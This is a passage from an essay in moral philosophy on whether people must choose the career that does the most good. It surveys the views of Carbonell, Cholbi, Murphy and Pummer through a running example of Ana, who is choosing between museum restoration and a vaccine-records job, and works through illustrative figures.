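Jimmy, a nurse's aide in a nursing home, decides to quit and play online poker for a living. Carbonell sets aside versions of the case in which quitting would break some other duty, such as when Jimmy has children to feed, poker is illegal, or he walks out halfway through a procedure and leaves a patient to die. Nursing is still morally better than poker, but under Quit at Any Time he is free to leave anyway. But if the residents badly need his skills and nobody else has come forward to look after them, he might have to keep using those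 skills under the Burden of Expertise. If so, the two principles conflict, because he can't be free to leave today and also have a duty that he can fulfil only by staying.

Carbonell thinks the third principle is plainly true. In her example, a man collapses on a station platform and the only bystander can't help because she doesn't know how. She takes a CPR course at work that day, and on her way home another man collapses. This time she has to help if nobody else there knows what to do. Knowledge creates an obligation only when the moral case for acting was already nearly decisive, which is why people who know how to steal a car have no duty to steal one.

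Her example about a whole career is more controversial. Roz, who is 39, is the best surgeon in her area at repairing a rare heart defect in young children. If she left, some of them might die on the way to distant hospitals. She likes surgery and isn't burnt out, but she wants to do a doctorate in French literature and write a book. Carbonell thinks Roz must stay. Roz's colleagues might call her selfish for leaving, although they wouldn't normally say that of someone who had studied French literature since college.

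### Leaving without blame

To remove the conflict, Carbonell narrows the freedom to quit. Someone whose expertise has given her obligations must first deal with the immediate ones, such as the operations already in Roz's queue. She may then leave only if she moves to work with roughly the same moral impact or finds a comparable replacement. A book that a few dozen people might read probably wouldn't have the same impact as Roz's surgery, but she could still leave to write it if a comparable surgeon took over.

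Some obligations lapse because they are too demanding. In one of Carbonell's examples, the State Department asks Peggy, an anthropologist who wrote her doctorate on tribal politics in Waziristan, to advise it for a year. Her rare knowledge may oblige her to accept. But if the work brought death threats that kept her from sleeping, Carbonell thinks she might be free to stop, even if she could still do the job well. Likewise, an astronaut may miss a mission to be with a gravely ill child, but she may not miss it because she would rather be an ice skater.

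If Ana wanted to leave after eight years in the records office, she could not claim that the museum job had a similar impact, because it does only a sixth as much good. It is less clear whether the emptiness of the work would release her. Roz's case doesn't settle this, because Roz enjoys surgery and has another passion. If the emptiness had made Ana seriously depressed, the exception for mental health would cover her. If it only lowered her well-being by 4 units a year, she would be closer to the astronaut who wants to skate. So someone who leaves high-impact work because it feels empty needs a better reason than someone who never took it.

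Ana could also look for a replacement. Suppose she trained a colleague who had a 9% chance of success, compared with her own 10%.

If Ana stays: 0.10 × 1,200 = 120 units a year

If Ana leaves: (0.09 × 1,200) + 20 = 128 units a year

With this successor in place, Ana would do slightly more good by going to the museum, unless the successor had given up other useful work. Finding a replacement frees her to leave because other people would then lose little, so it does not justify leaving when they would lose 100 units a year.

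Donations might also free Ana to choose the museum job, if they count as part of a path's moral impact. She could then match the impact of the records job by working at the museum and donating about $430 more a year. Carbonell's condition compares only the old path with the new one, so a critic's objection that Ana might have given the money anyway would not affect the result.

### When the obligation begins

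Carbonell argues that nobody has to acquire expertise just because it would later bring obligations. She imagines Esther, a law student in Minnesota who is considering a class in a Hmong dialect. If Esther became fluent, she would have to help Hmong refugees at her law school's clinic, because they have no other source of help. But she doesn't have to take the class. A translation tool might make interpreters unnecessary by the time she finished, and countless other skills would also let her help someone.

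The obligations usually begin when a person passes a public threshold, such as finishing a CPR course or graduating from medical school. Carbonell chooses these thresholds because she thinks obligation depends partly on what people can reasonably expect of one another. She accepts that they are somewhat arbitrary, since someone who fails the bar exam by one point may know as much about a prisoner's case as someone who passed. Trainees can therefore have obligations too, but only if no fully trained person is available and helping wouldn't stop them from finishing their training. A medical student on a month's placement in a rural area might have to work extra hours, but she wouldn't have to leave medical school and move there.

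This makes a trial year in the records office riskier for Ana than it seemed. By the end, she might be the expert the programme couldn't spare, even if the museum had kept her post open. She would do well to agree in advance on who would take over.

It is also hard to see why past training should matter so much. Suppose Ana has managed vaccine records for years, and Beth could learn to do it in a week. The same children lose protection whether Ana leaves or Beth refuses to start. Yet Ana's expertise may oblige her to stay, while Beth can appeal to Life Path Freedom. Carbonell admits that her view might seem to punish excellence. She replies that if your knowledge lets you relieve suffering, having to go on doing so is not such a bad problem to have. This reply is less likely to console someone who finds her work empty than a surgeon who likes hers.

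Peggy's case raises a further difficulty, because she was happily teaching when the State Department approached her. If expertise can oblige her to take up new work, it might also oblige Ana to accept the vaccine programme's first offer, provided Ana already has the rare skills it needs. The main difference is that Peggy would be away for a year and Ana for forty. Carbonell could say that forty years is too much to ask, but she doesn't say where the limit is.

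### Careers and marriages

Cholbi gives people more freedom to choose a career. He calls a choice identity-based when it concerns who we are and who we will become. Marriage is his main example, because in choosing a spouse we decide what will matter to us for the rest of our lives. He thinks careers shape our lives at least as much. A student who decides to become a heart surgeon is drawn both by her interest in physiology and by the kind of person she hopes to be.

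In Cholbi's example, Stella adores Truman and asks him to marry her. Truman likes her, but not enough for the marriage to be good for him. Her family and their friends all hope he will accept. Accepting would devastate Truman, but refusing would devastate far more people. Cholbi thinks Truman may still refuse, because people are entitled to marry largely based on what is best for them. He concludes that they may choose careers in the same way, as long as the career isn't wrong in itself. Restoration and records management are different careers, so by this argument Ana may choose restoration.

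Two differences between the cases weaken the comparison. Stella presumably wants a husband who loves her, and Truman can't give her that by marrying her out of duty, but a vaccine works just as well if the person managing the records is bored. Marriage would also bring Stella into Truman's home and intimate life, whereas the vaccine programme would take only Ana's working hours.

The stakes differ too, since Stella's family would be disappointed but nobody would die. A closer parallel would be a princess whose marriage to a foreign king would end a war. Some people would still say that she may refuse, but perhaps because of what marriage involves rather than because every choice that shapes a person's identity is exempt. If the king asked her only to spend her career as his ambassador, her refusal would be harder to defend.

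Cholbi is right that a duty to do the most good could take away much of a person's control over who she becomes. But Care, who agreed that a career can be part of who someone is, still put service to others first. To reach the opposite conclusion, Cholbi has to show that losing this control outweighs what other people would lose, and the marriage example doesn't show that when the benefits to strangers are large.

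### Gina's two jobs

Cholbi sets a stricter standard for jobs than for careers. A career is a kind of work, while a job is a particular post. Lionel Messi's career was professional football, and when Cholbi was writing, his job was playing for Barcelona. People with the same career can do very different amounts of good, since one architect may design housing for the homeless while another designs prisons. Cholbi therefore thinks that when we choose a job, we must do our fair share to make the world better, though not the most we can.

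Cholbi applies this to Gina, the biochemist choosing between laboratory research and lobbying. The research might one day lead to treatments for unpleasant but not fatal diseases. As a lobbyist, she would work for ChemStart, a company whose drug helps premature babies fight infections without antibiotics. Cholbi thinks it is permissible for her to choose the research, assuming it contributes significantly to the world.

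Cholbi treats laboratory research and lobbying as two jobs within one career, but many people would call them different careers. If they are, his argument about identity would let Gina choose the laboratory without asking whether she was doing her fair share there. How much she owes other people shouldn't depend on whether we call the two options jobs or careers. In the essay's abstract, Cholbi applies the fair-share standard to careers as well as jobs, which avoids the problem but also removes the special freedom he gives people in choosing a career.

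Cholbi has two reasons for thinking that Gina is permitted to turn ChemStart down. One is that the demand on her would never end. Once officials approved the first drug, some company would probably develop another, and a duty to do the most good would require her to lobby for that one too. This is a good reason to limit how much she must give up over her life, but it doesn't show that she may refuse the first offer, because she could lobby for three years and then return to the laboratory.

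His other reason is that her classmates could lobby instead. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the drug would prolong the lives of 300 children a year. If a classmate would win approval on the same day as Gina, Gina's lobbying would prolong no additional lives. But if the classmate took a month longer, about 25 fewer children would have their lives prolonged.

Cost of a month's delay: 300 ÷ 12 = 25 children

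Gina's case is easy only if the other applicants are as good as she is. Cholbi says that requiring her to take the job might be reasonable if no other biochemist could lobby successfully, which is roughly Ana's situation. Gina's case therefore doesn't show that we may decline work when much of the good would be lost.

### How large a fair share is

Cholbi defines a fair share as the part of our collective duty to improve the world that would fall to each of us if everyone did their part. People who have led happy, prosperous lives or have more jobs to choose from will probably owe more than others, so Ana's share may be larger than average. Someone who can't find a job that does enough good should try to make up the difference by volunteering or giving to charity. But Cholbi doesn't say how large a share is, and he doubts that anyone can measure it precisely.

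We can invent the missing figures to see what such a limit would do. Suppose that meeting the world's needs would take 2 billion units of good a year and that 50 million people are as well placed to help as Ana.

Equal share: 2 billion ÷ 50 million = 40 units a year

The museum job does 20 units of good, so Ana would have to do another 20, perhaps by giving about $86 a year. She could then stay at the museum, even if the records job would do 12 million units. Unlike Scheffler's multiplier, a fair share is at least based on the size of the need and the number of people who could help, but it ignores how little Ana might lose by doing more.

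We would also have to decide whether Ana's restoration work counts toward the duty. Cholbi sometimes describes the duty as making the world a better place, which includes giving museum visitors pleasure, and sometimes as addressing misery and injustice. On the second description, her 20 units might not count, and she would then have to produce all 40 elsewhere.

### Murphy's rule against doing other people's share

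Cholbi draws on the philosopher Liam Murphy, who defended fair shares in a 1993 article and then in his book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). Murphy objects less to how much utilitarians ask of us than to how unfairly they divide the burden, since anyone who does their part must also make up for those who don't.

DiGiovanni (2012) reports in *Against Collective Consequentialism* that, according to Murphy, a utilitarian duty to do as much good as possible would require a successful student choosing between law and philosophy to go to law school and then join the highest-paying firm. But other moral theories can restrict people just as severely. They may also require a parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance to take the best-paid work available. Murphy's objection is that the student would have to give so much partly because other people give so little.

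He therefore proposes that the demands on a person should never exceed what they would be if everyone complied from now on. As DiGiovanni explains it, you imagine a world in which everybody does their part, estimate how well off you would be there, and then do as much good as you can in the actual world without becoming worse off than that.

Murphy measures a person's share by what that person gives up, while Cholbi writes mostly about what a person contributes. Suppose Ana would give up 1 unit of well-being a year if everyone did their part. On Murphy's measure, she could refuse the records job because it would lower her well-being by 4 units. But she would still have to do the most good she could while giving up 1 unit. On the earlier assumptions about donations, she would give $1,000 a year, which would do about 233 units of good. She would keep the museum job, and other people would gain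 more from her gift than they lost by her refusal.

### The second drowning child

The best-known objection to fair shares is a version of Singer's pond. Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could easily save one. John walks away, and Jane saves one child. She has then done her fair share, so the view seems to allow her to leave the other child to drown.

Horton (2011) reports in *Fairness and Fair Shares* that Murphy accepts that she may. Kugelberg and Stemplowska report in *Partial Compliance Theory* that he thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies but would apply to repeated ones. An exception for emergencies would save the second child, but it would probably not help children who need vaccines every year.

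Defenders of fair shares could reply that Jane's shoes are already ruined, so she may be no worse off for saving the second child. DiGiovanni answers with a case in which Jane wears an expensive watch on her left wrist. She is holding the first child in her right arm and would have to put the watch in the water to reach the second. If John had helped, the watch would have stayed dry, so she could apparently refuse for that reason. Most people would find this no better than refusing to ruin the shoes.

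The objection has force because John has been unfair to the child as well as to Jane. The 2008 post *fair shares and others responsibilities*, on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, makes this point, arguing that people in desperate need shouldn't have to suffer for others' failings either, and that they would suffer far more than we would.

In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) argues that the unfairness comes from John, not from the principle that Jane must help. If she saves both children, she can complain that John left her to do his part, but that complaint doesn't justify failing to save the child. Finley doesn't try to settle how much of other people's work we must take on.

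David Miller defends a weaker version of fair shares in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He thinks that once Jane has done her share, she has done all that justice requires, but that she may still have a humanitarian duty to save the second child. He also holds that duties of justice are enforceable, so the distinction could affect whether a bystander may force Jane to help. It matters less to someone like Ana, who wants to know what she ought to do.

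The work also has to be divided into fair shares at a fixed moment. Kugelberg and Stemplowska imagine ten adults standing by a pond where ten children are drowning. If one adult saves all ten, the other nine surely have no duty left, even though they have not done their shares. If a person's duty can shrink when someone else does more, it is hard to see why it should never grow when someone else does less.

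Horton keeps part of the fairness objection by treating unfairness as a matter of degree. It is unfair that Jane has to do more than her share, but saving a life matters far more than her small additional sacrifice. If that sacrifice were large enough, the unfairness might justify her refusal, even if the benefit to others were still great. This gives a sensible answer about the second child, and it may help Ana. If her fair sacrifice is 1 unit a year, the records job would require 3 more, or 120 over forty years, which is a much heavier burden than a wet watch. But other people would gain an expected 4,000 units, and Horton doesn't say how to weigh the two. We would again need something like Scheffler's multiplier, applied to whatever Ana gives up beyond her fair share.

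Ana would also have to show that the extra burden comes from other people's failure to help. If other capable records managers are refusing the job, she can say she is being asked to do their part. But if nobody else has the skill, the work might fall to her even if everyone did their part. Other people could share the burden by paying her more, and she could fairly complain if they didn't, but they couldn't do the job for her. The kind of rare expertise that obligates Roz to her patients would therefore make it harder for Ana to appeal to fair shares. Carbonell also doubts that other qualified people's refusal to help would weaken the obligation of the one person left who could.

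## Pummer on autonomy and career choice, 2016 to 2025

Neither Scheffler's multiplier nor Murphy's limit on fair shares would let Ana refuse the records job if higher pay left her better off there than at the museum. Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, thinks Ana might be free to refuse anyway, because she would be deciding what her own life would be like.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

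Pummer builds his argument on the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between requiring reasons, which make an act required if nothing opposes them, and permitting reasons, which can only make it permissible. When two requiring reasons conflict and nothing else is at stake, you must act on the stronger one. For example, if you can save a stranger's life only by bruising someone's arm, you must bruise it, because the requiring reason to save the life is much stronger than the one not to bruise the arm.

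Now suppose you can save the stranger only by losing both your arms. The reason to save him is as strong as before, but the loss of your arms gives you a permitting reason that seems strong enough to let you refuse. You may still save him, because a permitting reason doesn't require you to keep your arms.

This permission covers only your own losses. You could not let one stranger die in order to save another stranger's arms.

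People's need for vaccines gives Ana a requiring reason to take the records job, and the 4 units she would lose give her a permitting reason to decline it. Pummer calls a permitting reason prudence-based if it exists because helping would be worse for you overall. He argues that some permitting reasons must not be prudence-based.

### Medicine or music

Pummer imagines that you can spend decades working as a doctor or as a musician. You would enjoy the two equally, but medicine pays much better, so you would be better off overall as a doctor. You would also save many lives as a doctor and none as a musician. You have no prudence-based permission to choose music, since it would leave you worse off, but Pummer thinks you may still choose it.

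Pummer calls this compensated altruism, meaning that helping others is also better for you. He gives two more examples. In one, a musician could spend two years setting up a company that gets medicine to people in developing countries far better than anyone else can. She would not enjoy the work, but she would save many lives, make a lot of money and then go back to music. In the other, you can save a stranger from a collapsing building by sacrificing your arms, and you would immediately receive robotic ones that are stronger, more dexterous and free of arthritis. Pummer thinks it is permissible to decline in both cases.

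Pummer argues that strangers who need our help give us requiring reasons wherever they are. Suppose someone is drowning thousands of miles away, and you can put a life buoy within his reach by pressing a button. Many other people could do the same, but you are confident that they won't. It seems that you must press the button, even if you have to make a significant sacrifice. On Pummer's view, then, the musician has a requiring reason to help distant strangers, so she needs a permission to be free not to.

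### Five explanations that fall short

Pummer considers five other explanations of why you may refuse, and tests each by changing the cases. The first is that your reward might never arrive. In his cases the reward is certain, but he thinks this makes no difference. If the company had an 80% chance of earning you $100 million and a 20% chance of earning you only slightly more than music would, even a cautious person would do better to set it up, yet you may still decline.

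Pummer thinks you would be just as free to refuse to help if you had accidentally swallowed a drug that made helping psychologically easy, so the difficulty of helping doesn't seem to explain why you may refuse. He says much the same about burdens, by which he means things that are bad for you in themselves, even if later benefits outweigh them. Even if the burdens of helping were tiny, it seems you could decline as long as your choice still made a big difference to how your life goes.

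Personal projects better explain why you may decline to help, since running a company for two years could badly disrupt a musician's work. Someone who has built her life around restoration could give the same reason. But Pummer thinks you may decline even if helping would not disrupt any project.

The last explanation is that you simply prefer music. Pummer answers with the button case, in which you must save a stranger from a falling boulder even though you would rather not press the button. If a bare preference could justify letting someone die, hardly anyone would have to help, because people who refuse to help usually prefer not to. So Ana can't defend herself just by saying that she would rather restore jugs. She has to point to something about the two jobs that makes her preference matter more than reluctance to press a button.

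One weakness of Pummer's method is that he mostly removes one consideration at a time. Burdens might justify refusing when no project is at stake, and a project might justify it when the burdens are slight. To show that something else can justify refusing, he needs a case in which no other explanation applies. The choice between medicine and music comes close, because the two jobs are equally enjoyable and the higher pay is certain. We can also suppose that you have no musical project yet and would find medicine easy to take up. It is then harder to be sure that you may still choose music, knowing how many people will die.

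### The Feature Choice View

Pummer calls his own explanation the Feature Choice View. On this view, at least when other people's rights are not at stake, you have an autonomy-based permitting reason to choose between options if and only if they differ in their valuable features. A valuable feature is anything it is appropriate to value, promote, honour or admire, such as creativity, health or wealth. Careers in music and medicine differ in this way, since music offers more scope for creativity and medicine offers more money. Even the choice between a tasty soup and a healthy salad supports a very weak permission.

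The permission is stronger the more the features differ, in both kind and amount. Medicine and music are very different kinds of work, and a career in either lasts for decades. The permission is weaker when choosing between an hour of physiology and an hour of violin practice, which differ just as much in kind but last only an hour. It is also weaker when choosing between careers as a violinist and a violist, which last just as long but are much alike.

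The permission to do less good is also stronger the more you favour the features of the option you choose. You may choose it partly because of them, have a passing interest in them, care deeply about them for years, or make them a central project of your life.

The two factors work differently. You can have a strong permission even if you only slightly favour one option, if the options are very different, but no amount of favouring gives you one when they are nearly identical. This is why you can't let a stranger drown to keep your shoes clean, however much you care about clean shoes, since they have very little value for your feelings to magnify.

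Pummer also suggests an "elitist" version, in which features of greater objective value support stronger permissions. On that version, Ana would have a stronger permission than Tom, who loved copying out old bus timetables. Even on the ordinary version, Tom would have to identify something about the copying that is appropriate to value.

### Tinted glasses and missed interviews

Pummer uses a choice between two jobs to show that autonomy does not justify every choice of career. In one job you would wear red-tinted glasses at work for decades, and in the other green-tinted ones. You will never care about the colour. The only other difference is that you would save many lives in the green job and none in the red one. Pummer argues that you must take the green job, and that we are therefore not each entitled to a fixed amount of moral freedom. If all your chances to help were like this one,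 you would have to help every time.

The example also shows that a difference between options counts only if the option you choose has a valuable feature that the other lacks. The red job saves no lives and has nothing to offer except its colour. The other job saves many lives, so the two jobs would count as very different if every valuable difference counted.

Pummer also considers whether it matters whose life you are shaping. In one case, you are driving to an interview that would start your career in music. If you miss it, you will go into medicine, which would be better for you, but you mildly prefer music. You can save a life by giving $1 to charity, but only if you slow down and miss the interview. Pummer thinks it is permissible to keep driving.

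Suppose you are driving a bus, and your only passenger, a stranger, is on his way to an interview like this. He mildly prefers music, so you mildly prefer it for him. Pummer thinks you must slow down and save the life. On his view, a mild preference can support a strong permission to shape your own life, but not a stranger's. He allows that you might have a strong permission to help shape someone else's life if you cared more deeply about what it contained, as a parent might.

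Pummer doesn't think autonomy gives people extra freedom to cause harm. If you could reach your interview only by speeding up, and the extra fumes would later kill a distant stranger, it would be wrong to speed up. This helps his view avoid Kagan's objection that Scheffler's multiplier would let Ana spoil a vaccine shipment to protect her job.

### Sacrifices over a lifetime

If strangers give us requiring reasons all the time, it may seem that we have to help almost all the time. Suppose you could save a life by giving up an hour. An hour is a small loss, so your permission to keep it seems weak, and the same will be true of each later hour. But an hour every day for forty years adds up to 14,600 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

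Pummer thinks that the sacrifices you make over your life can strengthen your permission to refuse a small one now. Philosophers can disagree about whether this depends on the sacrifices you could make or on those you will make. A miser could give a great deal but never will, and it seems odd to let him refuse today because of generous acts he isn't going to perform. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Pummer suggested that the permission depends on the sacrifices people reasonably expect to make, at least when we judge them by what they know.

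This matters less for Ana's job than for smaller choices, because the 160 units she would lose over forty years are already a lifetime's sacrifice. But if she gives away a tenth of her pay throughout her career, she still has a better case for keeping the museum job than someone who gives nothing.

According to Sinclair's *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024), Pummer concludes in the book that many of us must spend at least 10% of our time and money helping others, and that anyone who gives only this minimum must use it as cost-effectively as possible. So even if Ana may keep her job on Pummer's view, she probably still has to do something else to help others.

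### Ana's two permissions

Unlike Pummer's musician, Ana has a prudence-based permission, because the records job would make her worse off. She also has an autonomy-based permission. Restoration offers her beauty, skill with her hands and daily contact with the past. She strongly favours these things, and in the records office she would go without them for decades.

Ana would also forgo less good than the musician. If saving a life is worth 1,000 units, as we supposed earlier, the 4,000 units that others would gain over forty years equal four lives. The musician would fail to save many lives. So if the musician may choose music, Ana may surely choose the museum, provided that restoration differs from record-keeping about as much as music differs from medicine.

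The Feature Choice View also helps Ana at 22, when Lange's argument gave her very little support. She has spent only one summer in the workshop, but the two careers would fill her next forty years with very different things, and Pummer holds that even a mild preference between them may be enough. At 45 she has fewer years left to decide about, but she cares more about how she spends them.

Pummer does not say how to combine the two permissions. If they simply added up and M were 10, her 4 units of well-being would justify leaving 40 units of good undone, and autonomy would have to justify the other 60. But he thinks they may interact in more complicated ways. The musician who was offered two years of running a company might have to accept if it would make her much happier and healthier and give her many deep friendships. But if music were her only passion and taking the job meant never returning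 to it, he thinks she could refuse however much better off it would make her.

The same would be true of Ana if the vaccine programme kept raising its offer. If restoration is one of several things she enjoys, the benefits to her might eventually become so large that she had to accept, but no salary could oblige her to leave if it is her only passion. This concerns only her own gain, so it doesn't follow that she could stay no matter how many other people would die.

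### Objections to the view

Pummer declines to say how we should measure differences between valuable features. This causes no trouble when we compare music with medicine, but it does in the case of the clinic that offered Ana a job repairing its equipment. The work is skilled repair, like hers, but she would be repairing blood-pressure monitors instead of beautiful old jugs. If the two jobs are like playing the violin and the viola, she has almost no autonomy-based permission to refuse the clinic, and if they are more like music and medicine, she has a strong one. Even if we could measure the difference, Pummer's view does not include a threshold for how large it must be to justify leaving 40 units of good undone.

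Pummer's verdicts also rest on intuition, and he often introduces them by saying how things seem to him. Kagan could repeat his complaint that philosophers assume such permissions instead of defending them. Pummer can reply that his view explains why we judge the musician differently from the man in red glasses, although each fails to save many lives. That is a point in its favour, but he designed the view to fit these judgements, so they can't provide much independent support for it.

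Pummer also doesn't settle why autonomy should matter, but he describes two possible grounds. The first is that we have moral property rights over our bodies and possessions, which would mean little if we were required to use them to help others whenever we could do so without sacrifice. But the person choosing between tinted glasses owns his body and time as fully as the musician does, so property rights don't explain why he has to take the more useful job and the musician doesn't. The second ground is the value of being able to choose between options when neither is morally required. This fits the two cases better, because being able to choose between red and green glasses has very little value. Pummer admits, however, that it can look like wishful thinking to infer that we have a freedom because it would be good to have it.

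A consequentialist will reject the argument because, if you choose music, many people will die and you will be worse off yourself, so the choice has nothing in its favour on an impartial count. She can also explain why choosing music seems permissible. Real doctors in rich countries save few lives that others would not have saved, and people often hate careers they chose for the money, so it takes some effort to keep Pummer's assumptions in mind. The glasses case partly answers this explanation, because it asks us to imagine just as many deaths and most of us readily agree that you must prevent them. But we may still be picturing the musician as unhappy in medicine, which nobody would think about the man in green glasses.

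### From whether to help to where

So far we have assumed that if Ana may stay at the museum, she may also take any useful job she likes. Pummer had already questioned assumptions of this kind in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016). He argued that someone who is free to give nothing might still have to give to an effective charity if she gives at all. About half of the 300 or more people he asked thought the opposite was plausible.

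In Pummer's main example, one runaway train is heading for one stranger and another is heading for a hundred. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm on its track, and you will lose the arm either way. Pummer assumes this loss is large enough that you may do nothing. You may also save the hundred, but it seems wrong to save the one, because you would be deliberately refusing to do something much better that requires no greater sacrifice.

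Ana would be in the same position if a literacy charity offered her a job that would do 40 units of good a year, and she would lose 4 units by taking it, just as she would in the records office. On Pummer's argument, she is permitted to take the records job, which would do three times as much good as the literacy job, and perhaps also to stay at the museum. But she is not permitted to take the literacy job, although it would do twice as much good as the museum job.

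It seems strange that Ana could do wrong by moving to a more useful job. The philosopher Jeff McMahan asked whether, among people who are free to do nothing, the only one who does any good could be the only one who does wrong. Pummer replies that whether an act is wrong can depend on what else you could have done. If the literacy charity and the museum were Ana's only options, nobody could object to her teaching people to read. But because the vaccine programme has also offered her a job, she has no excuse for doing so little good with a sacrifice she is willing to make.

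A related worry is that people who accept this argument will stop helping. If Ana were told that the literacy job was wrong, she might go back to the museum, which would be worse for everyone but her. Pummer points out that an argument can be sound even if believing it has bad effects. He also suggests that it might be wrong for her to switch to doing nothing merely to avoid the wrong of helping badly, since she could avoid that wrong by taking the records job, with no extra sacrifice. She would need a better reason to stay at the museum, such as the loss she would suffer by leaving.

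### Sinclair's replies

Thomas Sinclair has criticised these arguments twice. In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?* (2018), he argues that they only partly reject consequentialism, because they still assume that we should normally do the most good and may do less mainly when doing the most would require a large enough sacrifice. He thinks we should start with people's duties and the claims others have on them, and distinguish meeting a claim from doing an optional kindness. An argument like Pummer's might then show that we must meet claims effectively, but it wouldn't apply to every generous act. Even when claims conflict, we might not always have to help the larger number.

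If nobody has a claim to Ana's working life, both the literacy job and the vaccine job would be gifts, and she could choose whom to help. This view is attractive for careers but fits the train case less well. The hundred people presumably have no claim to your arm, yet it still seems wrong to sacrifice it to save the one instead. A defender of the view could say that the hundred gain a claim once you are willing to lose the arm, because your loss no longer explains why you won't save them. But then people who need vaccines might gain a similar claim on Ana once she is willing to leave the museum.

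In a Q&A for the University of Illinois Press, Pummer describes his later book as thoroughly non-consequentialist. He says we have requirements to help because helping would prevent serious harm to people in danger, not because it promotes the good.

Sinclair questions this basis too. He imagines that you are cycling to work when a five-year-old slips through a school's faulty gate and heads for a dangerous river. You could have saved the child if you had been on the lookout, but you don't notice. Even if you have warned the authorities for years that a child would eventually die there, Sinclair thinks you have not done the kind of wrong you would do by leaving a child in Singer's pond. Someone who sees a drowning child and walks on shows that the child's life hardly matters to him, but failing to notice a child doesn't show this.

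Sinclair therefore doubts that we have a requiring reason to help whenever someone is in need and we can help. He thinks it may also matter whether we have registered their plight and engaged with it. Most people know about global poverty roughly as the cyclist knew about the gate, without knowing of any particular person in danger. If he is right, Ana may not need permission to stay at the museum, because she may have no requiring reason of this kind to leave.

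She differs from the cyclist, though, because she has read the vaccine programme's offer and knows what it could achieve, even if she can't name a child it would save. It would also be odd if she could avoid a duty by taking care not to visit the clinic. Sinclair accepts that inattention can be wrong, as when an abusive parent doesn't think to check on a child in the bath. But we expect parents to watch over their children, and he says we would need a theory of our responsibility for strangers before blaming people for not paying attention to them. He also allows that failing to help distant people may be wrong in some other way. Pummer told the University of Illinois Press that the objection is worth taking seriously.

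### When one cause means more than another

Suppose Pummer is right about the trains, but Ana would find teaching people to read more meaningful than keeping vaccine records. Pummer thinks losses to a person's projects and concerns can justify doing less good, as can losses of well-being. So he thinks you may give $1,000 to a charity close to your heart, such as one that fights blindness, even if another would do slightly more good with it.

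Pummer doesn't think this protects every favourite cause. McMahan argued that a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people may give her fortune to dogs, because giving it to people would be a greater sacrifice for her. Pummer changes the train case so that if you saved the hundred, you would lose your arm and also get a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one. He thinks the philanthropist can't cite a slight preference for dogs to justify doing far less good, unless she is very badly off or has already sacrificed a great deal for others.

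We can use the multiplier to see how this would affect Ana. Suppose she would lose 4 units of well-being a year in the records job but only 3 in the literacy job, because she would find some meaning in that work.

| Ana's choice | Loss to others | Well-being she keeps | M needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum instead of literacy job | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Museum instead of records job | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Literacy job instead of records job | 80 | 1 | 80 |

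If M is 30, she may stay at the museum, but she may not leave it for the literacy job, because the extra meaning would save her only 1 unit a year and other people would lose 80. At that value of M, she could justify the literacy job only if she would lose at least 2.7 units more in the records office than by teaching.

A larger difference in meaning might excuse Ana, but Pummer is cautious about that too. He suspects that it is wrong to do much less good only to avoid a moderate setback to your projects. He is less sure when the better option would moderately reduce your well-being. So Ana might have a stronger case if she said that keeping records would make her unhappy than if she said that teaching fitted her projects better.

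The Feature Choice View gives Ana a better defence. Choosing one charity over another mostly affects other people's lives, and Pummer says his view therefore leaves room for a duty to give to the more cost-effective charity. But choosing a job also changes the worker's own life. Ana would spend decades either teaching adults or checking records, which are quite different activities, so she seems to have an autonomy-based permission to choose teaching even if both jobs would leave her equally well off. If so, Pummer's 2016 argument restricts people's choice of charity more than their choice of job.

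This defence depends on what Ana would do all day. If a blindness charity and a vaccine programme both wanted her to keep records, in similar offices and for the same pay, the two jobs would be almost as alike as those in the tinted-glasses example. She could say that blindness meant more to her, but that would probably justify only a small loss of good to others.

A donor can usually split her money between causes. Pummer thinks that even if she is permitted to give part of it to a cause close to her heart, she may have to give the rest where it does more good. Ana can't easily split a full-time job, but she can donate as well. If about $430 does 100 units of good, as we assumed earlier, she could take the literacy job and make up the missing 80 units by giving about $344 a year more than she would have given if she had worked at the records office.
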